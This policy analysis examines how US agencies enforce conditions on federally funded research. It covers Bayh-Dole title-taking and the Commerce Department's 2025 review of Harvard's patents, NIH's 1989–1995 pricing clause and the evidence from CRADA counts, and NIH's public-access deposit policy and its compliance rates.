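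A later article in *Science* (2024) gave a higher estimate, that 28 percent of patents from federally funded research fail to disclose the support. IPWatchdog's *Claims That Scientists are Underreporting Federal Support on Patents* (2024) called the method deeply flawed because it relied on the funding that scientists acknowledged in academic papers. The objection is reasonable, because scientists often thank every funder of the laboratory, including funders whose money played no part in the invention. The 28 percent could therefore include many patents that did not have to disclose federal support.

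The true rate is probably between these estimates. Most owners seem to acknowledge the public funding eventually, but a substantial minority do so late or never. Compliance with the duty to report an invention's use could well be worse, but outsiders can't check it.

### Campbell Plastics

The clearest example of an agency taking title to an invention is *Campbell Plastics Engineering & Mfg., Inc. v. Brownlee* (2004), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases and many government contract disputes. In September 1992 the Army hired Campbell Plastics, a small company, to develop parts of a protective mask for aircrews. The contract required the company to report inventions on DD Form 882 at least once a year. Richard Campbell, the company's president, submitted the form three times between October 1992 and September 1994 and never listed an invention.

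During those years the company told the Army a good deal about the invention in other ways. It sent drawings and progress reports about joining the mask's parts by sonic welding, and in January 1993 it delivered two masks with welded side ports. By June 1997 the Army had written its own report, which described the invention in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

Campbell Plastics approached a patent lawyer that August, which started the two-month reporting period. It applied for a patent in October 1997 and received it in April 1999. The patent stated the government's licence and march-in rights, and the company told the Army about the patent eight days after receiving it. But the company had never reported the invention on the form, so the Army's contracting officer demanded title.

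The company argued that the Army had known everything about the invention all along and had suffered no harm. The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that if scattered drawings and faxes counted as disclosure, officials could never be sure which document mattered, while a single form lets officials send the invention to the people who decide whether the government needs to protect its interest. The judges also held that "harm to the government is not a requirement" for taking title. They noted that the form had no obvious space for the technical description the contract required, but the company had conceded that the form was compulsory.

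This makes taking title much easier than marching in. The agency has to show only that the owner missed a deadline or used the wrong method of disclosure, not that the public lacks anything. The main legal limit is that a court can review whether the official abused their discretion, because the clause allows the agency to take title but doesn't require it to. The court considers whether the official acted in bad faith, whether the decision had a reasonable basis in the contract, how much discretion the official had, and whether the official broke the law.

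The court did not decide whether the Army had given up the requirement when it stopped asking for the form after September 1994, because Campbell Plastics did not raise that argument in time. Another patent owner could still argue that an agency can't ignore missing reports for years and then take the patent.

### The end of the 60-day limit

Until 2018, if a funding recipient missed the deadline for disclosing an invention or electing title, the agency had 60 days after learning of it to ask for title. NIST's *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2018) removed that limit, despite a number of objections. NIST reasoned that an owner's failure could deprive the government of its rights "through no fault of the funding agency". An agency with thousands of inventions to track could easily have missed the 60-day deadline.

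The old limit did give owners a reason to report their own mistakes, though. A university that found it had missed a deadline could tell the agency, wait 60 days, and then license the patent without worrying about that lapse. Under the new rule, that wait could last indefinitely. Several commenters asked for a deadline by which the agency must answer a request to formally waive its claim, but NIST declined in 2023 to set one. A university that finds an old mistake may now be better off saying nothing, which is a perverse result for a reporting rule. A limit of a year or two might have served both agencies and universities better.

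Owners can contest a demand for title. The agency must explain the demand in writing and allow an appeal to the head of the agency. If the facts are in dispute, it must also hold a hearing much like the one in march-in proceedings.

The new rule covers funding agreements signed after 14 May 2018. An agency can apply it to an older agreement only by amending that agreement, and then only from that point on. The 60-day limit therefore still applies to many existing patents, so an agency that has known about a late disclosure for years may have lost its claim.

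### Manufacturing waivers

The manufacturing duty works differently because the university must deal with it before granting a licence. If a university wants to give a company the exclusive right to sell a new battery in the United States, but the company plans to build it in South Korea, the university must first ask the funding agency for a waiver. It has to show either that it made reasonable but unsuccessful efforts to find a licensee likely to manufacture in the United States, or that manufacturing there is not commercially feasible.

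Several commenters asked NIST in 2018 to make some waivers automatic. NIST refused because the Act provides for waivers "in individual cases". An agency that turns down a waiver request must give written reasons, and the university can appeal within the agency.

The duty has large gaps. It doesn't apply to non-exclusive licences, and the standard clause doesn't define "manufactured substantially". Enforcement also gets harder once the university has signed the licence. The agency can ask for annual reports on the invention's development, first sale and royalties, but the standard list of items doesn't include where the licensee makes the product. An agency that doesn't add that question may never learn that production has moved abroad.

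### The letter to Harvard

On 8 August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* reports that Lutnick accused the university of breaching its legal and contractual duties and announced "an immediate comprehensive review". He alleged that Harvard had failed to disclose inventions and elect title on time, to observe the preference for American industry, and to take effective steps to put its inventions to use. The first failure, if proved, would let an agency take title, and the other two are grounds for march-in.

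Lutnick gave Harvard four weeks, until 5 September, to list every patent from federally funded research and prove that it had complied with the Act. Agencies should already have held records of the inventions Harvard had reported, in iEdison or their own files. A complete list could help them find unreported inventions, but the demand also put the burden of proof on the university before anyone had identified a breach.

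The Commerce Department's power to carry out the threat is doubtful. The standard clause gives the funding agency the right to take title, and the head of that agency, or a delegate, decides whether to march in. For an invention made under an NIH grant, those powers belong to NIH or its parent department. If several agencies funded an invention, they can choose one of them to administer the government's rights. Commerce writes the regulations through NIST, but this does not give it other agencies' rights. It could act on inventions it funded itself, but for the rest it would probably need the funding agencies to act or to delegate their powers.

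No agency has publicly announced that it has taken title to a Harvard patent or licensed one against the university's wishes. Harvard disputed the allegations, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication. Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, reported in October 2025 that the university had not issued a response.

A legal dispute over the patents would raise largely untested questions. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that Harvard could claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Harvard had more than 900 technology licences in 2024, and compulsory licences to competitors could reduce their value. The government's best answer, in MBHB's view, is that Harvard agreed to these terms when it accepted the money.

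MBHB also suggests that Harvard could point to decades in which the government never used its power to take title. But the Army used that power in *Campbell Plastics*, which undermines the argument. Harvard would do better to rely on the bad-faith test from the same case and argue that Commerce was using Harvard's patents to win a different dispute.

### Enforcement or leverage

That dispute began in April 2025, months before the letter, when the administration froze Harvard's federal funding, accusing the university of failing to address antisemitism. The freeze covered more than $2.2 billion in grants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). On 3 September, two days before the deadline for the patent list, District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were unconstitutional and restored the money.

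The government appealed, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. By then the government's lawyers had largely stopped defending the cuts as a response to antisemitism. They argued instead that Burroughs had no power to restore terminated grants, because disputes about money under federal agreements belong in the Court of Federal Claims. According to *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026), they accepted that she could hear Harvard's free-speech claims. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university needed relief that the claims court could not give.

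Judge Sandra Lynch questioned the government closely about how it had reached its decision. "There was no investigation," she said. "There was simply an announcement." In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed the government's antisemitism suit against Harvard, finding that it lacked evidence of current civil rights violations, Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Antisemitism Case Against Harvard* reports. (Harvard also opposed the proposed grant rule, which would make such terminations easier, according to Sweet (2026), in *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*.)

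The patent review can reasonably be seen as overdue enforcement. Lutnick said taxpayers deserve "the benefit of the bargain", and the audits since 1994 give some reason to think they haven't always received it. Agencies have rarely checked compliance, which outsiders mostly can't check themselves. Harvard has a large patent portfolio and the staff to manage it, so it would be a sensible place to start a wider audit.

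But the review did not look like the start of a wider audit. Lutnick wrote only to Harvard, which was already suing the administration, and his allegations were broad. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the 2021 study of late corrections, told Higher Ed Dive that she saw a clear political motivation for the review but no stated legal theory. She also doubted that the review would be an effective punishment, since many universities make no money on their patents.

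Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, who supports march-in to make drugs more affordable, also thought the move looked like an abuse of the Act. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which opposes march-in over drug prices, shared his worry. It accepted that the government must ensure compliance but wanted it to apply the law evenly.

The evidence favours the explanation that the review was meant to give the administration leverage over Harvard. Commerce could weaken that explanation by identifying particular inventions for which Harvard missed deadlines, or by auditing universities that the administration had no dispute with. Lutnick said he also planned to write to the University of California system, but a letter to one more university system would not be a general audit.

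Both explanations could be true, because Harvard may well have missed some deadlines. Large universities have so many inventions, and the rules are so detailed, that few could be confident they had complied fully. If agencies seldom enforce a duty, breaches accumulate, and an official can later investigate almost any recipient and probably find one. The same could happen with public compute if providers imposed detailed reporting duties and ignored late reports until a developer fell out of favour.

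### A share of the revenue

In September 2025 Lutnick told *Axios* that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents that come from federally funded research. Zhang reports that Lutnick proposed to begin with a few universities and then negotiate a "master deal". NIST then issued a broad call for funding proposals under which recipients might have to pay royalties to the Commerce Department or otherwise share revenue with it. But the administration's deals to restore funding to Columbia and Brown did not mention patents.

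A federal claim to half the profit would change the terms set by the Bayh-Dole Act in 1980. It is hard to reconcile with the standard clause, which requires a university to share royalties with its inventors and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition, Congress considered a similar scheme in early versions of the Act but dropped it after agencies concluded that it would deter companies from licensing inventions.

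The sums also look small beside Lutnick's ambitions, which included paying for Social Security. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated that the government already collects 20 times more in taxes from university research parks than it would get from half of all university royalties. This suggests that even a small fall in commercialisation could cancel the gain, though it doesn't prove that the policy would lose money, because those taxes would not all disappear if the government took a share of royalties.

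Some critics want to change the current system for other reasons. Heather Wilson, president of the University of Texas at El Paso, told a House committee in February 2025 that universities do "a lousy job" of getting their inventions into companies, and that the Act may be part of the problem. A revenue share would do little to fix that, and could make it worse by giving companies another reason to avoid federally funded inventions.

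The argument continued in October 2026, when Joseph Allen attacked proposals to manage federally funded research like a government venture fund (*Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, 2026). Allen worked for Senator Bayh when Congress passed the Act and has led the Bayh-Dole Coalition, so his opposition is unsurprising. Under NIST's approach, applicants at least learn about the possible charge before they accept the money. Lutnick's master deal could apply to patents from awards that universities had accepted on the old terms, and universities with frozen grants would find it hard to refuse.

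## The fair-pricing clause NIH adopted in 1989 and dropped in 1995

Unlike a university with frozen grants, a drug company can usually refuse new terms from NIH. From 1989 to 1995, NIH asked companies it wanted to work with to accept a clause about the price of drugs that came out of the work. Some companies certainly refused, but the yearly counts of agreements show a small effect at most. Opponents of pricing conditions still often cite those counts as proof that the clause drove industry away.

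The dispute is mainly about cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, which Congress authorised in 1986. In a CRADA, a company and a government laboratory carry out an agreed research plan together. The company may contribute money, staff, equipment or an experimental drug, and the laboratory may contribute anything except money. If government scientists invent something during the project, the company gets the first chance to negotiate a licence, which can be exclusive. The company gains expertise and access instead of cash, so a CRADA resembles a compute allocation more closely than a research grant does.

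### What the clause required

AZT, the first drug to slow HIV, went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had helped develop it, and the price angered Congress and the public. NIH responded in 1989 by adding a pricing clause to its model cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and its model exclusive licence. The clause would not have covered AZT itself, because the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, had neither kind of agreement with NIH for the drug.

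The clause applied when a company took an exclusive licence to an invention that NIH scientists had made, whether in a CRADA or on their own. The government could then ask the company for confidential documents showing a "reasonable relationship" between the product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. Under the model licence, the company could still earn a reasonable profit and no agency could set the price.

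In 1994 two panels of outside advisers and officials reviewed the clause. Their reports, which NIH (1994) published together, record the complaint that it set no standard for a reasonable relationship and no penalty for a company that failed to show one. As written, the clause exposed companies to little more than some paperwork. But industry panellists said the uncertainty bothered them, because they couldn't tell how or when the government might intervene in a price.

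Individual agreements could be tougher than the model. *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal* (Love, 2024) describes two that Bristol-Myers Squibb accepted. The first was an exclusive licence for ddI, another HIV drug, signed in January 1988, when NIH was already negotiating early versions of the clause. The licence allowed the government to license competitors if the company could not justify its price. Bristol-Myers launched ddI in 1991 at roughly 30 to 40 percent below AZT's original price, according to *Proposals for Reforms* (Love, 2026).

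The second agreement, a CRADA for the cancer drug Taxol, had a weaker clause. Bristol-Myers agreed only to take the public investment and health needs "into account". The National Cancer Institute gave the company a list of 15 cancer drugs and asked it to charge no more than their median price, and the company set its price just below that. Critics thought this was far too generous to the company. NIH had taken the drug through its clinical trials and was making it for $0.25 a milligram, while Bristol-Myers charged $4.87.

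James Love of KEI testified to Congress at the time about how NIH was applying the clause, and thought the agency should have pushed harder. He still believes that the clause moderated both prices. That is plausible for ddI, where the licence contained a real threat, but nobody knows what the company would have charged without it.

### Why NIH dropped it

By 1994 about ten firms had told NIH they were unwilling to sign agreements containing the clause. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Merck was understood to be among those refusing such CRADAs, and that Pfizer wanted the clause deleted before it would take part in another. NIH scientists told the panels that they had given up on possible collaborations because companies objected.

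Harold Varmus, NIH's director, removed the clause in April 1995. NIH said the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting benefit to the public. Only six products, not including ddI, had come out of CRADAs since 1987, and none was under an exclusive licence, so there had been almost nothing for the clause to apply to. NIH added that no law required or expressly authorised the clause, and that its expertise was in research, not pricing. Varmus argued that it made no sense to worry about a product's price until the product existed.

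The announcement gave no figures for the loss. The second panel had reported "no decline" in the number of CRADAs or licences, though it had heard that some kinds of collaboration were becoming difficult or impossible to negotiate. Barbara McGarey, the deputy director of NIH's technology transfer office, also said in BioWorld's *The Reasonable Pricing Clause Controversy* that the numbers weren't falling, but that this did not prove the clause had no effect on them.

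### The number of agreements

NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* report the number of agreements signed each fiscal year (October to September). NIH had signed only five before 1987.

| Fiscal year | Pricing clause | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Before | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1988 | Before | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1989 | Adopted | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | In force | 32 | – | 32 |
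| 1991 | In force | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | In force | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | In force | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | In force | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 | Dropped in April | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | After | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | After | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | After | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | After | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | After | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Opponents of the clause point to the last column, which shows that agreements fell from 42 to an average of 32 a year while the clause was in force, then jumped to 87 and 153 after NIH dropped it. *Comments Before the US Senate Help Committee* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the episode a "natural experiment", meaning a real-world change that isolates a cause almost as well as a planned trial would.

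### Did the clause cause the slump?

Most of the jump comes from a change in what NIH counted. In 1996 it began signing a new kind of agreement, the materials CRADA, which closely resembles the agreements laboratories already used to pass research materials to one another. Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, points out that in 1997 NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs, exactly the average for the years under the clause. The other 121 were materials CRADAs.

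This objection refutes the dramatic version of the claim, but it doesn't show that nothing changed, because 1997 had the lowest count of the five years after repeal. Standard CRADAs averaged 40 a year from 1996 to 2000, about a quarter more than the 32 a year from 1990 to 1995. The clause may have caused some of that difference, but the count often changed by ten or more from one year to the next without any change in the clause. NIH signed only 22 standard CRADAs in 2006 and 23 in 2007, fewer than in any year under the clause.

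Opponents could reply that the materials agreements were part of the recovery. NIH complained in 1995 that companies were withholding research materials even outside CRADAs, and some may have become more willing to share once the clause was gone. Testing this would require data on how many materials NIH received from companies before 1996, which the CRADA figures don't include.

The biotechnology market is another possible cause. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Reasonable Pricing Clauses* (2023), from a health-law centre at Harvard, notes that an index of biotechnology shares rose 374 percent between 1995 and 2000, when companies would have had more money for research of every kind. But the number of standard CRADAs didn't follow share prices closely. It rose to 41 in 1993, when biotechnology shares fell by about a third by Love's figures, and dropped to 34 in 2000, near the top of the boom. Love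 also divides the number of CRADAs by a share index and by NIH's budget, and finds that both ratios were higher under the clause. These ratios are weak evidence, because share prices and the budget grew so fast that the ratios would have fallen for almost any steady activity.

The obvious comparison group for this natural experiment is other federal agencies, none of which used a pricing clause except the Bureau of Mines. NSF's *Strategic Research Partnerships* reports that the Department of Agriculture had 98 active CRADAs in 1989 and 229 in 1995. NIH's signings stalled over the same period, which seems to count against the clause.

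However, the Agriculture figures include every agreement in operation, while NIH's include only new ones. If each NIH agreement had lasted four years, NIH's active total would have risen from 76 to 134 between 1989 and 1995, an increase of about three-quarters, even though the number it signed each year did not rise. Agriculture's total still grew faster, but it did not grow from 1991 to 1993, although Agriculture had no pricing clause. Crop companies also face different risks from drug companies.

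Both sides have largely neglected the evidence from licences. The clause applied to exclusive licences as well as CRADAs, yet the number of licences that NIH and its sister agencies granted rose from 50 in 1989 to 160 in 1995, which suggests that companies weren't avoiding NIH. But the figures don't separate exclusive licences from non-exclusive ones, which the clause didn't cover, so companies may have switched from one to the other.

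NIH probably lost some collaborations because of the clause, perhaps several a year, but the counts aren't enough to confirm even that. Every agreement also counts equally in them, though losing one company with a unique experimental drug could matter more to NIH than losing ten routine projects. The testimony from NIH's own scientists is better evidence of that kind of loss than any total.

### Access plans since October 2025

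Many members of the second 1994 panel wanted NIH to replace the clause with an "accessibility plan", which companies would submit much as they already submitted commercialisation plans. NIH issued a similar policy in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration delayed it, then reissued it in July with minor changes, and it took effect on 1 October 2025.

The policy covers companies that want to sell drugs, vaccines or medical devices based on patents the government wholly owns, usually because NIH's own scientists made the invention. An applicant must explain how it will promote access for patients in the United States, including how it will make the product affordable, as far as "commercially reasonable" terms allow. NIH will not grant a licence until it has approved the plan, which then becomes part of the licence (NIH 2025). If the company breaks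 its commitments and negotiation fails, NIH can narrow the licence, end its exclusivity, charge an extra royalty or terminate it, none of which the 1989 clause provided for.

NIH does not require any particular price. Its suggestions include matching prices in other developed countries or keeping price rises within inflation, as Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, notes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *NIH’s Access Planning Policy for Patent Licenses* (2025). According to NIH's *FAQs*, companies can propose changes to a plan at any point, and can ask for a waiver if planning for access would not be commercially feasible and would hinder access overall.

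Joseph Allen of the Bayh-Dole Coalition attacked the policy in IPWatchdog's *Trump Administration Adopts Innovation-Killing Biden NIH Licensing Guidelines*. He predicted that most companies were "more likely to walk than to accept these new burdens", and that start-ups would suffer because investors would fear later government intervention. Allen relied partly on the 1990s, when he said partnerships with industry "cratered", but the figures for standard CRADAs do not support that claim. NIH acknowledged that many commenters on its draft, whatever their view of it, thought the requirement could deter companies.

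Contreras has nearly the opposite concern. In the second part of his Petrie-Flom Center analysis, he argues that the licensing officers who will probably approve the plans have no objective criteria and little incentive to insist on strict terms when a company resists. Lawyers could then weaken the commitments further when they draft the licence. As an example, he cites the celebrated pricing clause in Regeneron's federal contract for a COVID-19 treatment, which had so many loopholes that it was effectively useless.

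No uptake data exist yet. NIH's published licence figures stop at fiscal year 2025, which ended the day before the policy began, and the access plans stay confidential until a product wins approval, which can take many years. A further fall in later figures would not show that the plans had driven companies away, because NIH's commercial patent licences had already fallen from 62 in 2021 to 25 in 2025. Some of the first licences after the policy began will also have no plan, because it exempts applications submitted before October 2025.

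### When companies can refuse

Bristol-Myers accepted pricing terms when the government had something valuable to offer. Six companies had responded when NIH sought a partner for ddI, and for Taxol, NIH had the trial results that a company needed to win approval. Bristol-Myers had made a similar bargain in 1983 over cisplatin, a cancer drug it already sold. The health department let it remain the only seller for five more years in exchange for a 30 percent price cut and $35 million for independent research.

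An ordinary CRADA offered much less. The research was often at an early stage and most projects never produced an invention, so the company was weighing an uncertain benefit against an open-ended worry about price. One drug company's representative on the 1994 panel similarly suggested that price might be a fair subject for negotiation once the government had identified a marketable product, but that the clause did not belong in most CRADAs.

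Love, who has campaigned for pricing conditions since the early 1990s, writes that he and KEI have always recognised that they will block some agreements. He favours a general rule with public waivers, so that an agency can make an exception when a condition would stop a worthwhile project. H.R. 10094, a bill introduced in the House in August 2026, takes this approach. It would require reasonable prices for medical products developed with federal support, unless the health secretary justified a waiver with an economic analysis and a public hearing.

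A waiver helps only if the company is willing to ask for one. A company that refuses to collaborate isn't bound by the condition, and the agency loses both the collaboration and its influence over the price. A public compute provider would face the same problem with developers that can get chips elsewhere.

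## NIH's requirement to make papers free to read

Academic scientists can't turn NIH down as easily as drug companies can, because NIH is the world's largest public funder of medical research and many laboratories depend on its grants. Since 2005 NIH has asked the scientists it funds to put a copy of each paper in PubMed Central, its free online archive, where anyone can read it within a year of publication. NIH has kept this request nearly the same and added a penalty for ignoring it. In 2005 there was no penalty, and scientists deposited under 4 percent of eligible papers. By 2014 NIH was holding back grant money until they complied, and the rate had reached 82 percent. But most of the increase came before NIH held back any money, and journals did much of the depositing.

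### A request, then a law

In May 2005 NIH began asking scientists to deposit their final manuscripts, the versions that had passed peer review but that the journal had not yet edited and laid out. According to NIH (2009), this took an author about ten minutes. Authors could delay public release by up to 12 months, a period known as an embargo. Two-thirds of the comments on the draft policy had favoured a six-month limit, but NIH chose 12 months in deference to some publishers.

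By the end of that year scientists had deposited 1,636 of about 43,000 eligible papers, or 3.8 percent, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006), which summarises NIH's figures. NIH told Congress that lack of awareness did not seem to be the main reason for the low rate. The most likely explanation is that depositing a paper did little for a scientist's career and scientists faced no penalty for skipping it. Nine of the 11 members of NIH's advisory group on the policy voted to make deposit compulsory.

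NIH later gave a much higher figure, 19 percent, for the whole voluntary period from May 2005 to December 2007. That figure counts papers "from all sources", which would include articles that journals sent to the archive themselves, while the earlier 1,636 papers came in under the policy. Authors may also have become more cooperative after 2005, but the 19 percent can't show that.

Congress put the requirement into NIH's annual funding law in December 2007 and made it permanent in 2009. The requirement covered papers accepted for publication on or after 7 April 2008. Scientists had to deposit the manuscript in PubMed Central on acceptance, and it had to be public within 12 months of publication. From 25 May 2008, scientists who cited their own NIH-funded papers in a grant application or progress report had to give each paper's PubMed Central article number, or a reference number showing they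 had submitted the manuscript.

NIH estimated that it collected 56 percent of eligible papers a month between April and August 2008, the first five months of the legal duty. The journalist Richard Poynder, using NIH documents, gave rates of 49 percent for the end of 2008, 70 percent for the end of 2009 and 75 percent for 2012. The two figures for 2008 differ slightly, perhaps because NIH's was an early estimate, but both are far above 19 percent.

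NIH achieved this without visibly punishing anyone. It could have used the usual sanctions for breaking the terms of an award. When Poynder asked how often it had done so, NIH replied that its institutes sent letters to scientists who had not complied, and that it kept no statistics. It had funded more than 228,000 grants in the previous five years. In November 2012 the journalist Bob Grant wrote in *NIH To Enforce OA Policy* that the policy had until then been "only loosely enforced, if at all".

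### How much of the work journals did

The 2007 law lets scientists submit a paper themselves or "have submitted for them" a copy, and publishers took on much of the work. Hundreds of journals send the archive the published version of every NIH-funded article, so the author doesn't have to do anything. Other publishers deposit individual articles when the author asks, usually for a fee. Others upload the author's manuscript, which the author then approves. NIH reported that the number of publishers agreeing to send in published articles rose significantly after the law passed.

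The law doesn't bind publishers, so they must have had their own reasons for uploading manuscripts. NIH told Poynder that some wanted the visibility of PubMed Central, some wanted to offer authors a service, and some wanted to control which version the public saw. In June 2008 NIH gave them another reason by letting a publisher that uploaded a manuscript set the length of the embargo. Before then, authors sometimes approved the upload but chose a shorter embargo than the publisher had requested.

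Nobody has published a good count of who deposited which papers. In a comment on Poynder's article, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60 percent of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers deposit for authors. Elsevier had an interest in showing that publishers were helping. A few years later, Becker Library's *NIH Public Access Compliance*, a guide from Washington University in St. Louis, reported that six in ten NIH-funded papers in NIH's submission system were author manuscripts. Both figures could be right, because publishers can upload authors' manuscripts.

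Many scientists could comply without knowing about the requirement, by publishing in the right journal, so a compliance rate of 75 percent doesn't mean that three-quarters of scientists remembered it.

### The hold on continuation awards

On 16 November 2012, NIH announced that it would stop processing a continuation award if any paper from the grant did not comply with its public access policy (NIH, 2012). The change applied to budget years starting on or after 1 July 2013 (NIGMS, *Progress Reports and the Public Access Policy*, 2013).

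The hold works through the progress report that comes before each continuation award. The scientist submits this report two months before the new budget year begins, according to NC State University's *NIH Public Access Policy*, and the check on papers is part of that process.

1. The scientist lists the papers that came from the grant, using an online NIH bibliography that shows whether each one complies. A paper without an article number counts as provisionally compliant for up to three months after publication, according to Florida State University's *NIH Public Access*, a library guide.
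2. The university submits the report. NIH's system accepts a report that lists a non-compliant paper but displays a warning, as University of Alaska Fairbanks' *NIH RPPR Overview* (2015) describes.
3. The system automatically emails the scientist, who has until two weeks before the new budget year to respond.
4. The scientist sends evidence that the paper now complies, or a satisfactory explanation. NIH's example of a good excuse was that the sole author had died before finishing the deposit.
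5. NIH processes the award once it has the evidence or the explanation.

NIH officials still have to judge excuses, but they don't have to investigate anyone, hold a hearing or prove that the scientist meant to break the rule. The scientist can usually end the hold with a few minutes' work. A scientist could try to avoid the hold by leaving the paper off the list in the progress report, but the recipient certifies that the report is complete, so the omission would make that certification a false statement to the government, which is more serious than a late deposit.

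In January 2013 NIH also announced the Public Access Compliance Monitor, a tool that lets universities track whether their NIH-funded papers comply. Because grants go to the university, a scientist who forgot to deposit a paper now put the university's income at risk, and the monitor helped administrators find missing papers before NIH did. The monitor mattered because the scientist in charge of a grant is responsible for every paper that comes directly from it, including papers by other people, though any co-author can make the deposit.

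### What the hold achieved

Deposits rose before NIH had delayed any awards. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reproduces figures from *Nature* showing that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, compared with an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12. Scientists whose budget year began on 1 July would have been preparing their progress reports at about that time. Some of the surge was probably a backlog of older papers, since NIH had estimated that its grants produced about 80,000 papers a year, or fewer than 7,000 a month.

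Two months after the hold began, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of NIH's institutes, had delayed roughly 20 percent of its continuation awards, according to NIAID's *Complying With Public Access in Progress Reports*. University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance* mistakenly presents this figure as covering all of NIH. The figure also probably overstates how many grants had missing papers. NIAID's staff noticed that many scientists who filed on paper had left out the printed list that NIH accepted as proof of compliance, so some awards may have been delayed only because that list was missing.

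NIH keeps no agency-wide count of the awards it delays. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reported that NIH's compliance rate rose from 75 percent to 82 percent by April 2014. The table compares this with the earlier rates and one later figure, from GAO's *Federal Research* (2026).

| Period | What happened if nobody deposited the paper | Compliance |
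|---|---|---|
| May–December 2005 | Nothing | 3.8% |
| May 2005–December 2007 | Nothing | 19%, from all sources |
| April–August 2008 | A letter, if anything | 56% |
| End of 2009 | A letter, if anything | 70% |
| 2012 | A letter, if anything | 75% |
| April 2014 | NIH held the next year's money | 82% |
| 2015–2024 | NIH held the next year's money | 87% free to read |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. GAO looked at about 1.1 million papers that NIH had helped to fund and counted those the public could read, including papers that were free on a journal's website.

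By these figures, turning the request into a legal duty raised compliance far more than the hold did. Some of that increase came from scientists responding to the law, and some from publishers making the deposit of papers part of their own work. The hold then added seven points, closing more than a quarter of the remaining gap to full compliance, even though the scientists who had still not complied after four years were presumably the hardest to persuade.

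A similar rise in Britain makes it more likely that NIH's hold caused the increase. The Wellcome Trust, a large research charity, had required free access since 2006 and paid the fees that some journals charge for it, yet only 55 percent of the papers it funded met the requirement in March 2012. It then began withholding grant payments too, holding back 63 in a year, and by April 2014 compliance had reached 69 percent. Neither funder exempted a group of grants from the new rule for comparison, and both were publicising their policies at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much of either rise came from the threat to withhold money.

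### Twelve funders compared

In 2018 Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto, who study scientific publishing, compared compliance across 12 funders in North America and Europe. They identified 1.3 million papers that fell under the funders' rules and checked whether each was free to read in a repository or on a journal's website. Two-thirds of the papers were free to read, according to *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies* (Wareham 2018). NIH and Wellcome had the highest rates, around 90 percent. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council had the lowest, about 23 percent, according to *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* (Winter).

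An obvious objection is that medical researchers may simply be more used to sharing papers than social scientists are. Compliance was indeed almost complete in biomedicine and lower in the social sciences, chemistry and engineering. But Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that the funder mattered more than the culture of the field. Canada's health research agency supports this. It funds the same kind of work as NIH, but only about half of its papers were free within a year of publication. (The true gap may be smaller, because some of the other half may have been under embargo.)

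Larivière and Sugimoto attributed the differences between funders to enforcement, deadlines and infrastructure, and gave most weight to infrastructure. These causes are hard to separate because the funders that enforce their rules also tend to have good archives. NIH had PubMed Central, journals that deposited papers for authors, a deadline at acceptance and the hold on grant money. The Canadian health agency asked scientists for links to their papers, but Winter found it unclear what would happen if they didn't provide them. The agency's version of PubMed Central closed in 2018 after attracting only 4 percent of the studies the agency funded.

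That failure shows that an archive is not enough. Wellcome's record before 2012 also supports this, since authors had somewhere to put their papers and someone to pay the fees, and 45 percent of papers still didn't comply. But NIH reached 75 percent with good infrastructure and almost no enforcement. These results suggest that infrastructure accounts for most of the difference between a poor compliance rate and a fairly good one, and that the threat of losing funding accounts for much of the rest.

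### The duty to post trial results

NIH did much less to enforce another publication duty. A 2007 law generally requires whoever is responsible for a clinical trial of an FDA-regulated drug or other product to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the trial's main completion date. The penalties look far heavier than a delayed grant payment. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The government can also withhold federal grants, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a note by the law firm McDermott.

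The health department's inspector general (2022) audited NIH's oversight of all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. Those responsible had submitted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12, and not at all for 25. NIH had taken little enforcement action and kept funding new research by people who had not reported their last trial. NIH agreed to enforce the reporting requirement, and in March 2023 the inspector general recorded its recommendations as implemented. This shows that NIH changed its procedures, but not that more scientists reported their results.

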